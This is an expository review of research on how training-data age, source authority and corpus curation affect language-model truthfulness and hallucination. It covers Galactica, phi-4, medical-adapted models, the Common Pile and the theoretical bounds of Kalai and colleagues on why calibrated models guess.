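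Models did worse when the test was either older or newer than their training text, and the loss was steeper when it was newer. For example, models trained on text up to 2022 did worse than older models on tests from the Obama years. Longpre and colleagues didn't test truthfulness, and part of the loss may come from changes in vocabulary and topics. The age of the pretraining text had no clear effect on models with only 20 million parameters.

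### A corpus can be older than its stated date

Developers usually give a training cutoff, but most of the text may be much older. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured how well language models predicted monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. The month with the lowest perplexity is a model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia.

The RedPajama models were trained on a corpus that included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but they predicted the versions from mid-2019 best. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in the corpus came from versions older than 2023. Most of it came from web crawls, which contain many old copies of Wikipedia articles hosted on other sites. Programs that delete duplicates often missed these copies because they differed in small details, such as the numbering of citations.

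Three families of models trained on the Pile, an older public corpus, had effective Wikipedia cutoffs close to their stated date of March 2020. The Pile contained three copies of that version of Wikipedia. When other developers removed the repeated copies and retrained the same models, the effective cutoff moved earlier.

Perplexity reflects an article's wording as well as its facts, so a model that predicts the 2019 version best may still know who won an election in 2022. The method also covers only the start of each article. Still, it shows that adding one current copy of a source to the training data doesn't necessarily bring a model up to date.

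Later projects have tried to give models an exact date by controlling everything in the corpus. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes TiMaGPT, a series of twelve small models trained on Wikipedia revisions and news from before cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, and ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Their developers wanted to test forecasts without training the models on text about the events being forecast. A cutoff excludes later text, but it doesn't remove old claims from earlier text.

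### Models trained only on historical text

Some researchers have trained models only on old texts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The corpus consists of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, much like what a curator of authoritative text might have chosen in 1930. Ranke-4B is a similar project whose 4-billion-parameter models have training cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

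Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, with the same design and computing power. The twin did better on knowledge tests, but removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Poor transcription of the old text probably explains some of the rest. In a separate experiment, old text transcribed by standard software was 30% as efficient for training as the same text transcribed by people.

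They then measured how well talkie predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its predictions got worse for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This test doesn't show what the model would assert about those later events.

When asked in one sample conversation who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and gave his term as 1933 to 1937, with no sign of doubt. Roosevelt stayed in office until 1945, and no text from before 1931 could have reported his presidency. Levine and colleagues present the answer as evidence that later text had leaked into the corpus. This one answer doesn't show how often talkie makes false claims or how confident its answers usually are.

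Conversations with these models may not reveal what they have learned, either. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the researchers compared the probabilities of different answers, but much worse than commercial models when they had to write their own. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes another historical model, TypewriterLM, and finds that old-fashioned language strongly affects scores on modern tests, so a low score may partly reflect unfamiliar wording.

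### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A trusted assumption in computer science recently turned out to be false. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that, for some constant $\delta > 0$, no algorithm can solve every case in fewer than $2^{\delta n}$ steps. Researchers have used it for years to argue that many other problems are hard.

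In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm. Lance Fortnow covered the result in "The Exponential Time Refutation", a post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, gives the running time as roughly

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right).$$

The exponent is $n$ times $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, and that second factor shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. So for any fixed $\delta > 0$, the algorithm takes less than $2^{\delta n}$ time once $n is large enough. It is still far too slow to settle whether P equals NP.

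Every textbook finished before that month is now out of date on this point, but most of its sentences about the hypothesis are still true. In the table, "exponential time" means at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps for some fixed $\delta$.

| Sentence in an older text | Status now |
|---|---|
| "3-SAT requires exponential time." | False, and already false when written |
| "Nobody knows an algorithm for 3-SAT that beats exponential time." | True when written, now outdated |
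| "If the hypothesis is true, problem X requires exponential time." | Still true, but no longer a reason to think X is hard |
| "Problem X requires exponential time." | False for some problems, unsupported for others |
| "The hypothesis states that 3-SAT requires exponential time." | Still true |

Graph colouring shows why the fourth sentence is sometimes false. The task is to give each of $n$ points one of three colours so that no two linked points match. We can write this as a 3-SAT problem with $3n$ variables, such as "point 7 is red". One condition for each point requires it to have a colour, and three conditions for each link rule out matching colours. The new algorithm solves this in roughly $\exp(3n/\sqrt{\log 3n})$ steps, so the textbook claim that colouring requires exponential time is wrong.

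For other problems, researchers know how to translate 3-SAT into X but not X into 3-SAT, so a fast algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't provide one for X. The old argument that X is hard no longer works, but X may still be hard.

A careful author assumes the hypothesis at the start of a chapter and then proves theorems under it. Those theorems are still valid, so journals have no reason to retract the papers, and a builder who checks retraction records will find nothing. Deleting every text that mentions the hypothesis would remove correct proofs and definitions. If a builder splits a textbook into shorter documents, the assumption may end up in one and the theorem in another, where the theorem reads as an unconditional fact.

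### Four ways to handle old text

The simplest option is to drop text older than some limit. Suppose a builder has equal numbers of medical reviews from each of the past 20 years and keeps only those from the last 5.5. By the earlier formula, the share of reviews that are still current rises from 36% to 72%, but the builder also discards 46% of the reviews that are still current. The loss would be worse in history or mathematics, where most old claims are still true.

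Deleting only superseded editions would waste less text. Guan and colleagues used a language model to find 3,411 sequences of guidelines in which an organisation had updated its advice on a topic, so the method could work for a large corpus. It would miss textbooks and web pages that repeat the old advice, just as deleting a retracted paper leaves the articles that cite it.

Putting a date on every document keeps the old text and lets the model learn when each claim was current. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes 2022 work by Dhingra and colleagues that made dates explicit in a model, so that users could ask for facts as of a given year. Dates are easy to add, much like the source labels that other developers use, but they are often wrong. TypewriterLM's developers filtered their largest source by each item's main date, so magazines that began before 1913 could bring in later volumes. A modern introduction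 to an old book causes the same problem. A new textbook can also repeat an old claim, giving it a recent date.

The Pile provides some evidence for giving recent text more weight. If old versions of Wikipedia outnumber the current one by four to one, including the current version four times makes the two equal. Three extra copies would add only about 0.4% to OLMo 2's corpus, which contains 4.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks out of about 3 trillion. But Cheng and colleagues measured perplexity, and a better match to recent wording doesn't guarantee fewer outdated answers. Giving more weight to recent research papers is also riskier than doing so for a current encyclopaedia, because other teams have had the least time to check new findings.

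Retrieval can also supply claims newer than the training cutoff. Vladika and colleagues added the first abstract from a PubMed search to each of their 512 questions. This raised five models' F1 scores, which measure accuracy across the three verdicts, by 3 to 16 points, but the best model reached only 42 out of 100. The first search result may be outdated or irrelevant. Guan and colleagues gave models more elaborate search tools, and the effect ranged from a loss of about 3% to a gain of 14%.

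Models can still give wrong or incomplete advice when they have the right document. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 changes to medical recommendations, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline each time. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6% of cases, but included every relevant detail of the new advice in only 77.9%.

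Models failed more often by leaving out a condition or misjudging which patients the advice applied to than by repeating the old advice. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, included every detail in 58.5% of its answers but kept outdated content in only 5.9%. An instruction to prioritise the new evidence reduced that to 4.3%. Two doctors reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers, chosen to include more failures than usual, and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically wrong.

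## Models trained mainly on authoritative text

The most direct way to test whether curation makes models more truthful is to train a model mainly on authoritative text and compare its answers with an ordinary model's. Since 2022 developers have done roughly this with scientific papers, Wikipedia, synthetic textbooks, medical journals and openly licensed documents. However, they rarely measured truthfulness, and the models they compared usually differed in other ways besides the source of their training text.

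### Galactica

In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a family of models for science with up to 120 billion parameters. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) argue that models trained on unselected text may repeat the misinformation in it. They wanted to know whether training a large model on a small corpus, chosen source by source, could work. Their corpus had 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from papers, and they trained on it several times. Most of the rest was academic code and reference works, and only 1% came from a web crawl.

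The largest model did well on scientific tests for its time:

| Test | Galactica | General models |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling equations in LaTeX, a typesetting language | 68.2% | GPT-3, 49.0% |
| Mathematics questions from MMLU | 41.3% | Chinchilla, 35.7% |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 20.4% | PaLM, 8.8% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 26% | OPT, 21%; BLOOM, 19% |

On TruthfulQA, it beat two general models with about 175 billion parameters each. If we treat the scores as independent, the 5-point lead over OPT has a 95% interval from 0.9 to 9.1 points. The lead is probably real, but it may be small. Random guessing scores a little over 20% on this version, so none of these models did well.

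Galactica's scores also rose with model size. The three smallest versions all scored 19%, the 30-billion-parameter version 24% and the largest 26%. In Lin and colleagues' tests, larger models were generally less truthful. A corpus of papers contains fewer popular myths to imitate, which would explain why the larger Galactica models didn't get worse.

Taylor and colleagues conclude from the low scores that training data alone doesn't explain why models do poorly on TruthfulQA. This seems right, but the scores don't show that the myths in web text are harmless. Scientific papers seldom discuss what happens if you smash a mirror. If a model's training data doesn't include the myth, it may not include the correct answer either, so the model has to guess.

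It is also unclear how much of the lead came from training on papers. Taylor and colleagues mixed 400 million tokens of questions, worked answers and other task examples into the pretraining text, and say they didn't separate the effect of these examples from that of the scientific corpus. Learning the style of journal articles could also have helped, since many of TruthfulQA's correct answers can be identified from their wording.

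### Why Meta withdrew the demonstration

Meta also put a public demonstration of Galactica online, where people could ask it to summarise research or write an encyclopaedia article. The company took it down after three days, on 17 November, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). Academics had found that it produced false scientific text. It sometimes credited real researchers with papers that didn't exist, as Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reported. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried it and wrote that its output was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Searches for some subjects, including AIDS and racism, returned nothing, probably because of automatic filters.

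Meta said it had paused the demonstration and that researchers could still use the models. *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022) called the output "alarmingly plausible nonsense".

The training method may have encouraged the model to hallucinate papers. Taylor and colleagues put special markers around the citations in their corpus so that the model would learn to suggest a reference for any passage. In published papers, a real reference nearly always follows such a marker, so the corpus had few examples of correctly saying that no suitable paper exists. Making the papers more accurate wouldn't have added such examples.

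These reports show that training on mostly journal papers didn't prevent Galactica from writing false science in the style of a journal. They don't show that it invented more than a general model would have, since people were looking for failures and didn't give OPT or GPT-3 the same requests.

### Further training on Wikipedia

Galactica differed from the general models in topic, style, corpus size and model size. Researchers can remove some of these differences by training an existing model further on trusted text and comparing it with the original. In 2022, Lee, Ping and colleagues did this with Wikipedia in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*. Their main model had 1.3 billion parameters.

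They gave the model the beginning of a text, such as a sentence about lung cancer, and let it continue. A program then picked out the names in the continuation (people, places, dates and so on) and looked for them in the relevant Wikipedia article. The error rate is

$$\text{name error} = \frac{\text{names that don't appear in the article}}{\text{all names in the continuation}}.$$

They also had a second model judge how many continuations followed from sentences in Wikipedia. The table gives the results for accurate opening sentences.

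| Further training of the 1.3-billion-parameter model | Name error | Continuations supported by Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 2.9% |
| Wikipedia, trained in the ordinary way | 52.5% | 2.8% |
| Wikipedia, with the article's title before each sentence | 34.4% | 4.2% |
| The same, learning only from the second half of each sentence | 31.6% | 7.6% |

Ordinary training on Wikipedia made no difference. Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons, both of which concern how models learn rather than errors in the articles.

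The training program cuts long documents into pieces, which separates facts from the names they belong to. For example, a sentence in an article about Barack Obama says that "he" was a senator from Illinois. If the piece doesn't include Obama's name, the model can't learn from it who the senator was. It may associate the fact with a name from some other text about senators. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a model credited the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar books. Putting the article's title in front of every sentence keeps the name and the fact together.

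Ordinary training also gives every token in a sentence the same weight. In "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister", which one model invented, nothing is false until after the word "is". Lee and colleagues therefore ignored the loss on the first half of each sentence. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, the loss became

$$L = -\sum_{t > n/2} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

They also tried choosing the cut at random or from the sentence's grammar, but cutting in the middle worked about as well.

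With both changes, the name error fell from 33.3% to 18.3% in a model with 530 billion parameters. Even without further training, that model had a much lower error than the small one, although both had the same pretraining corpus. Always choosing the most probable next token, instead of sampling among likely ones, also reduced the small model's error from 52.4% to 39.9% without further training, but about a third of its continuations then ended in repetition.

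The scoring should have favoured a model trained on Wikipedia, since Wikipedia supplied the answers. This makes the lack of improvement from ordinary training more convincing. But Wikipedia was already in the pretraining corpus, so the experiment tested the effect of training on it again. A model pretrained without any encyclopaedia might have improved more.

The later improvement is less convincing because the scoring is biased. A true statement counts as an error if it includes a name missing from the article, and titles may teach a model to stay closer to the article's subject. Lee and colleagues checked the measure against human judgements of 200 continuations. It correlated at −0.77 with one researcher's judgements, but at only −0.46 with the majority view of three annotators. In any case, the source was Wikipedia throughout, so the improvement came from how the model was trained on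 the text and not from the text's authority.

Researchers have since proposed many other ways to train models to be factual. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared five of them and found almost no significant improvement over the model before this training. Two of the methods lowered TruthfulQA accuracy, by about 18 and 25 points.

### Microsoft's phi models

Microsoft researchers instead had language models write textbook-like text for training. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes phi-1.5, whose new training data was about 20 billion tokens of such text on 20,000 chosen topics. The only human-written part of its corpus was 6 billion tokens of computer code. Later versions added web pages that a language model had helped select. According to *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), phi-2 matched models 25 times its size.

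*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 10 trillion tokens. The training data was 40% synthetic text, 20% code, 15% web pages, 15% rewritten web pages, and 10% academic papers, books and similar sources.

| Model | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MATH | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 56.1 | 80.4 | 3.0 |
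| Phi-3, 14 billion | 31.2 | 44.6 | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 42.9 | 75.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 74.6 | 39.4 |

GPT-4o generated some of phi-4's training data, but phi-4 scored higher than GPT-4o on both reasoning tests. It scored far lower than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, which tests short factual questions. Size explains part of this gap, since small models store fewer obscure facts, but phi-4 also scored lower than Qwen's model of the same size.

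The score is low partly because phi-4 was trained to decline questions it couldn't answer. Before this training, it almost never said it didn't know, and would make up a plausible answer if asked for the 297th-ranked tennis player. Abdin and colleagues found trivia questions that phi-4 usually got wrong and fine-tuned it to decline them. They also had GPT-4o write questions with no answer, such as when an invented person crossed the Atlantic, and trained phi-4 to decline those.

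The SimpleQA figures in the table are F1 scores, which can fall when a model becomes more truthful. This score combines the share of all questions answered correctly, $a$, with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, $b$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

In an example from Abdin and colleagues, a model that answers every question and gets 6% right scores 6. If it learns to decline 94% of the questions and gets half of the rest right, its score falls to about 5.7, even though its false answers fall from 94 per 100 questions to 3. They say that phi-4's base model, before fine-tuning, scored higher on SimpleQA than Qwen's model. The table therefore exaggerates phi-4's weakness in factual recall, and its improvement in truthfulness came from fine-tuning, not from textbook-like training text.

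Abdin and colleagues' trial runs are better evidence about the effect of the text itself. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model only on synthetic data and compared it with phi-3, which was also trained on web pages. The new model scored 4.9 points higher on MATH and 12.1 points higher on a programming test, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When rewritten web pages made up half of the training text, the loss on TriviaQA was 7.7 points. Abdin and colleagues also report that models trained only on synthetic data hallucinated more, but they give no figure.

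Smaller runs showed the same trade-off. Each model trained on 1 trillion tokens, with a quarter of the mix held fixed. When synthetic text filled the other three quarters, the model scored 3.3 points higher on MMLU and 3.0 points lower on TriviaQA than with phi-4's final mix. With a combination of synthetic and web text, the model scored 0.6 points lower on MMLU and 6.9 points higher on TriviaQA than with the final mix. After such results, the researchers put more knowledge-rich web text into phi-4 than the reasoning scores alone would have justified.

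This fits the concern that a narrow corpus leads to more guessing. A mechanics textbook covers the principles thoroughly but is unlikely to include the winner of a 1906 by-election. Even after its fine-tuning, phi-4 sometimes answered "Who is X?" with an invented biography when X was just a plausible name.

Synthetic textbooks, however, copy the style of textbooks, but no publisher or expert vetted them, so they are not authoritative sources in the usual sense. The synthetic-only model also saw each source more than 20 times, so repetition may account for some of the loss in general knowledge. The researchers based their synthetic text on passages from papers, books and web pages. They also report that small errors in these passages could badly damage the documents generated from them, which supports careful curation.

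### Medical models compared with their base models

Developers often take a general model and continue its pretraining on medical text, then report that it does better on medical exams. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten such models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with the general models they came from.

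Earlier comparisons often used the same prompt for both models, even though a small change in layout can affect one model more than the other. Jeong and colleagues chose a prompt for each model separately. When they gave the models three worked examples, they tried all 110 combinations of 11 layouts and 10 sets of examples, and kept the combination that worked best on practice questions. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times to see whether the difference between the two models could be due to chance. They counted a significant improvement as a win for the medical model.

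| Questions | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no examples given | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge, three examples given | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no examples given | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples given | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study, found that nearly all the medical language models it tested failed to improve consistently. The longer version added the clinical notes and a comparison after fine-tuning.

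Several of the ten models trained partly on exam questions or chatbot conversations, and the developers of two others didn't disclose their training text. According to Jeong and colleagues' list, the remaining four trained on journal articles, and two of them also trained on clinical guidelines. Each of the four answered 13 sets of medical knowledge questions. When given three examples, the four beat their base models 6 times, tied 20 times and lost 26 times. All 6 wins came from BioMistral, which never lost to its base model on these questions. BioMistral shows that training on journal articles can help, though its scores remained fairly low.

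Many of the losses seem to reflect how the models responded rather than missing medical knowledge. One model, BioMedGPT-LM, often refused to answer or produced irrelevant text, which counted as wrong answers. When Jeong and colleagues restricted the models to answering with a letter, losses on knowledge questions asked without examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6% and wins rose from 9.0% to 16.9%, making the two about equal. After fine-tuning on practice questions from each test, the medical models were ahead on medical knowledge by an average of 1.6% but had no consistent advantage on clinical notes.

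More medical text seems to have made little difference to accuracy on average. Jeong and colleagues note that the general models may already have trained on some of the same articles, just as Lee and colleagues' model had already trained on Wikipedia. If so, the results show only that extra passes through medical journals add little, and the journals may still have helped the first time.

These tests also gave no credit for declining to answer. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested hallucination directly, using Med-HALT, the set of medical questions on which Ganesh and colleagues found so many guesses. Recent general models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 typically resisted hallucination well from the start, while older models, including medical ones, often did badly. Because the medical models were older and often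 much smaller, the comparison can't show whether medical training helped or harmed them.

Later work has the same difficulty. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) mainly tests whether small models with further training on German medical text can compete with much larger general models. The comparison is useful to a hospital with a limited budget, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the medical text.

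### The Common Pile and the Comma models

The Common Pile comes closer to an equal comparison of corpora. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. The 30 sources include research papers, court decisions, patents, parliamentary debates, textbooks and Wikipedia. They also include chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos, because the researchers chose text by its licence, not its authority.

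Researchers filtered and reweighted the Common Pile, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens of it. They trained identical models on the same number of tokens from six other corpora. The Common Pile model scored highest on MMLU and ARC. On three tests of common sense, such as choosing a sensible next step in an everyday activity, it did significantly worse than models trained on FineWeb and two other broad corpora. The FineWeb model scored highest on most tests.

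The likely reason is that the Common Pile contains little text about hobbies and sports and few personal blogs. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that performance on one of these common-sense tests depends heavily on such text. FineWeb-Edu had a similar weakness on sport and entertainment.

KL3M, one of the other corpora, consists almost entirely of government documents, so it is probably the most official of the seven. The model trained on it scored lower than the Common Pile model on every test. Its official sources evidently didn't make up for their lack of variety, though neither corpus was chosen for accuracy.

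Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger models, called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters. They trained the first on 1 trillion tokens, and it beat earlier models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, on more than half of the tests. Again it was strong on school and university knowledge and weaker on common sense. They trained the second on 2 trillion tokens, which meant repeating some sources up to 16 times.

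The tests listed for the Comma models cover exam knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension and programming, but none measures truthfulness. The models are public, so other researchers could run TruthfulQA or SimpleQA on them, ideally alongside the 1.7-billion-parameter models from the equal comparison. Even if models that small scored near chance on multiple-choice questions, counting their invented answers to short questions could reveal a difference.

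### Authority, style, topic and corpus size

None of these tests isolates the effect of authority. The Common Pile comparison used the same number of tokens from each corpus, but the corpora differed in topic and style, and the comparison includes no truthfulness result. Lee and colleagues and Jeong and colleagues compared models with their own earlier versions, which removes differences in model size. However, they didn't give the earlier versions an equal amount of further training on ordinary web text, so either the trusted source or the extra training could explain a difference. Nait Saada and colleagues found that filtered web text beat the trusted set, but both sets were web text.

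Separating source from style would take four corpora with the same topics and the same number of tokens:

| | Textbook style | Casual style |
|---|---|---|
| Claims from vetted sources | Textbooks and reviews as published | The same texts, rewritten as forum posts |
| Claims from ordinary web pages | Web pages, rewritten as textbook chapters | Web pages as published |

If training on vetted claims reduced false answers whichever style the text was written in, the source would matter apart from its style. If only the textbook style reduced false answers, developers could get the same benefit by rewriting web pages in that style. Microsoft produced 290 billion tokens of rewritten web text for phi-4, so rewriting on this scale is feasible. The researchers would have to check a sample of the rewritten text, because a language model rewriting a page may correct some errors and add others.

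The existing tests compare as follows:

| Model and main training text | Compared with | Truthfulness result | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 120 billion parameters; 106 billion tokens, 83% papers | OPT and BLOOM, about 175 billion parameters each | 26% on TruthfulQA, against 21% and 19% | Topic, style, corpus size, model size, task examples in pretraining |
| 1.3-billion-parameter model; further training on Wikipedia | The same model before that training | Name error of 52.5%, against 52.4% | Amount of training; Wikipedia was already in the corpus and supplied the answers |
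| The same model, with article titles and the changed loss | The same model before that training | Name error of 31.6%, against 52.4% | Form of the text and training objective |
| 13-billion-parameter phi trial model; synthetic text only | Phi-3, 14 billion parameters | More hallucination, with no figure given; TriviaQA accuracy 14.8 points lower | Topic, repetition; a language model wrote the text |
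| Ten medical models, 7 to 70 billion parameters; mostly journal articles, guidelines and exam questions | The general model each came from | None; on accuracy, more losses than wins, but about equal when models could give only a letter | Amount of training, answer format, possible overlap with earlier text |
| Common Pile trial model, 1.7 billion parameters; 28 billion tokens | Identical models trained on six other corpora | None; higher on MMLU and ARC, lower on common sense than broad corpora | Topic, style, age of the text, repetition |

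## Errors that remain when the training text is accurate

False claims left in the corpus may explain some of these disappointing results. But a model would still say false things even if its builder removed all of those claims.

### Why a good predictor guesses

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider a corpus with no false statements. They study arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern predicts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example that the novel *The Shining* came out in 1977. A model can learn that year only by reading it, but it could learn the rules of arithmetic and work out that 572 is less than 120,523.

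Suppose the training corpus gives many people's birthdays, all correctly. New pages will give birthdays for people missing from the corpus, so a model that predicts text well must assign some probability to statements about those birthdays. The corpus doesn't show which of the 365 dates is right for each person, so the model has to spread that probability across the dates. When it generates text, it produces such statements about as often as it predicts them, and nearly all of them are false.

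The argument depends on calibration, which has a slightly different meaning for a model that writes text. Such a model is calibrated if the statements it produces with roughly the same probability appear in real text, on average, about that often. For example, if a calibrated model produces each of 1,000 statements with a probability of one in a million, together they should make up about one in 1,000 of the statements people write. Some of the 1,000 may be common and true, and others may be false and never written by anyone.

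Pretraining pushes a model toward this kind of calibration. If the model gave some group of statements too much probability in total, scaling that probability down would lower the loss. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 show something similar on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's confidence matched its accuracy well, and reinforcement learning made the match worse.

### From judging statements to writing them

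Kalai and colleagues extend the argument by comparing writing with an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Their imagined test contains equal numbers of true statements, drawn from the same source as the corpus, and random false ones. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives the statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements, and otherwise rejects it. If $j$ is the share of the test it gets wrong, the probability that it writes something false is

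$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2j - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model generates statements it would classify as valid and how often those statements occur in real text.

The proof has two parts. If the model accepts a tenth of all false statements, it gives each of them a probability above $1/|E|$, so it writes false statements at least a tenth of the time. If it rejects a tenth of true text, calibration requires it to write rejected statements about a tenth of the time. The true statements among these have a total probability of at most $|V|/|E|$, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The other rejected statements it writes must be false. Adding the two parts gives the formula, with a factor of 2 because each half of the test contributes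 only half of $j$.

For spelling, a good model makes almost no mistakes on the test, so the formula allows it to write without spelling errors. For birthdays missing from the corpus, the model can do no better on the test than a coin toss, so $j$ is about 0.5 and nearly every such birthday it writes is wrong.

Errors can also come from a model that is poorly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", its answer was either 2 or 3 in ten attempts. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Better training documents probably wouldn't have fixed DeepSeek-V3's error, since the model processes text as tokens rather than letters.

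### The birthday example

To estimate how many birthdays are missing from the corpus, both papers use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It divides the number of facts that appear exactly once by the total number of statements. The result, $s$, estimates the chance that the next statement will be about something new. If 20 of 100 birthday statements are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further statements would be about people whose birthday hasn't appeared yet.

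Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should give wrong birthdays at least about 20% of the time. With $N$ statements in the corpus and $|E|$ now the number of wrong answers per question, the full bound is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

which holds with at least 99% probability. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so the second term is about 0.005. For 100 million birthday statements the third term is about 0.015, and the minimum error rate is 18% less any miscalibration. For 1 million statements, the minimum is only about 8%, because the third term is much larger. They also prove that some calibrated model could keep its error rate down to about $s$, so the bound can't be much higher.

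The model might memorise all the birthdays that appear only once in the training text. They matter because their number indicates how many other birthdays are missing from the text.

### Assumptions and objections

The most important assumption is that the model answers when it doesn't know. The 2025 version of the theorem allows "I don't know" as a response, but a calibrated model gives that response only as often as it appears in the corpus, and people rarely write that they don't know someone's birthday. A model that declined every question would make no errors but would be badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise responds "I don't know", never hallucinates. Their result applies to models that have only been pretrained.

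The theorem also assumes that users ask about each person in proportion to how often the corpus mentions that person. Users would see fewer errors than the bound implies if they mostly asked about celebrities, and more if they asked about their neighbours.

Another objection is that real facts are less arbitrary than the theory requires. Someone's name gives a clue to their birthplace, and a person who eats the same lunch every day is easy to predict. Kalai and Vempala assume that, given the corpus, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and expected to come up equally often. They also prove a weaker result for moderate departures from these assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the assumption about how often statements come up, their bound is uninformative once the corpus is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements.

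The bound also leaves many hallucinations unexplained. Kalai and Vempala note that most published papers appear in several places, such as other papers' reference lists and their authors' web pages, so invented references are not statistically inevitable. Galactica, which was trained mostly on papers, still invented references. Limited capacity or the training method may cause such errors.

### Why cutting a corpus might increase hallucinations

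A filter that removes pages can turn facts stated several times into facts stated once. Suppose a corpus gives 200 people's birthdays once each and 80 people's birthdays ten times each, for a total of 1,000 statements. If a builder keeps pages at random, the expected results are:

| Share of pages kept | Birthday statements left | Birthdays stated once | Share stated once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
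| 50% | 500 | 101 | 20% |
| 10% | 100 | 51 | 51% |
| 2% | 20 | 17 | 87% |

In a much larger corpus with the same proportions, keeping only a tenth of the pages would raise the minimum error rate from about 20% to about 51%. Keeping half would make almost no difference, because nearly all the people mentioned ten times would still have several mentions.

This is an inference from the theorem, and neither paper tests it. Curators don't choose pages at random. A set of textbooks may repeat its main facts more often than the web does, which would lower the share of facts stated only once. That lower share could be misleading if it came from dropping whole subjects. For example, removing every obituary would leave mostly famous people's birthdays, each repeated many times, but users would still ask about the people in the obituaries.

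*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports the closest experiment. Miao and Kearns first trained very simple models on true facts about films. These models predict each item only from the one before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. Each training set had 10,000 biographies, counting repeats, and the share that appeared only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, a lower share led to fewer hallucinations.

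These results support the theory, but the researchers varied how often biographies were repeated while keeping the training set the same size. The sets with more repetition therefore covered fewer people, which also made them easier to learn. Cutting a corpus, by contrast, reduces both the number of people covered and the repetition.

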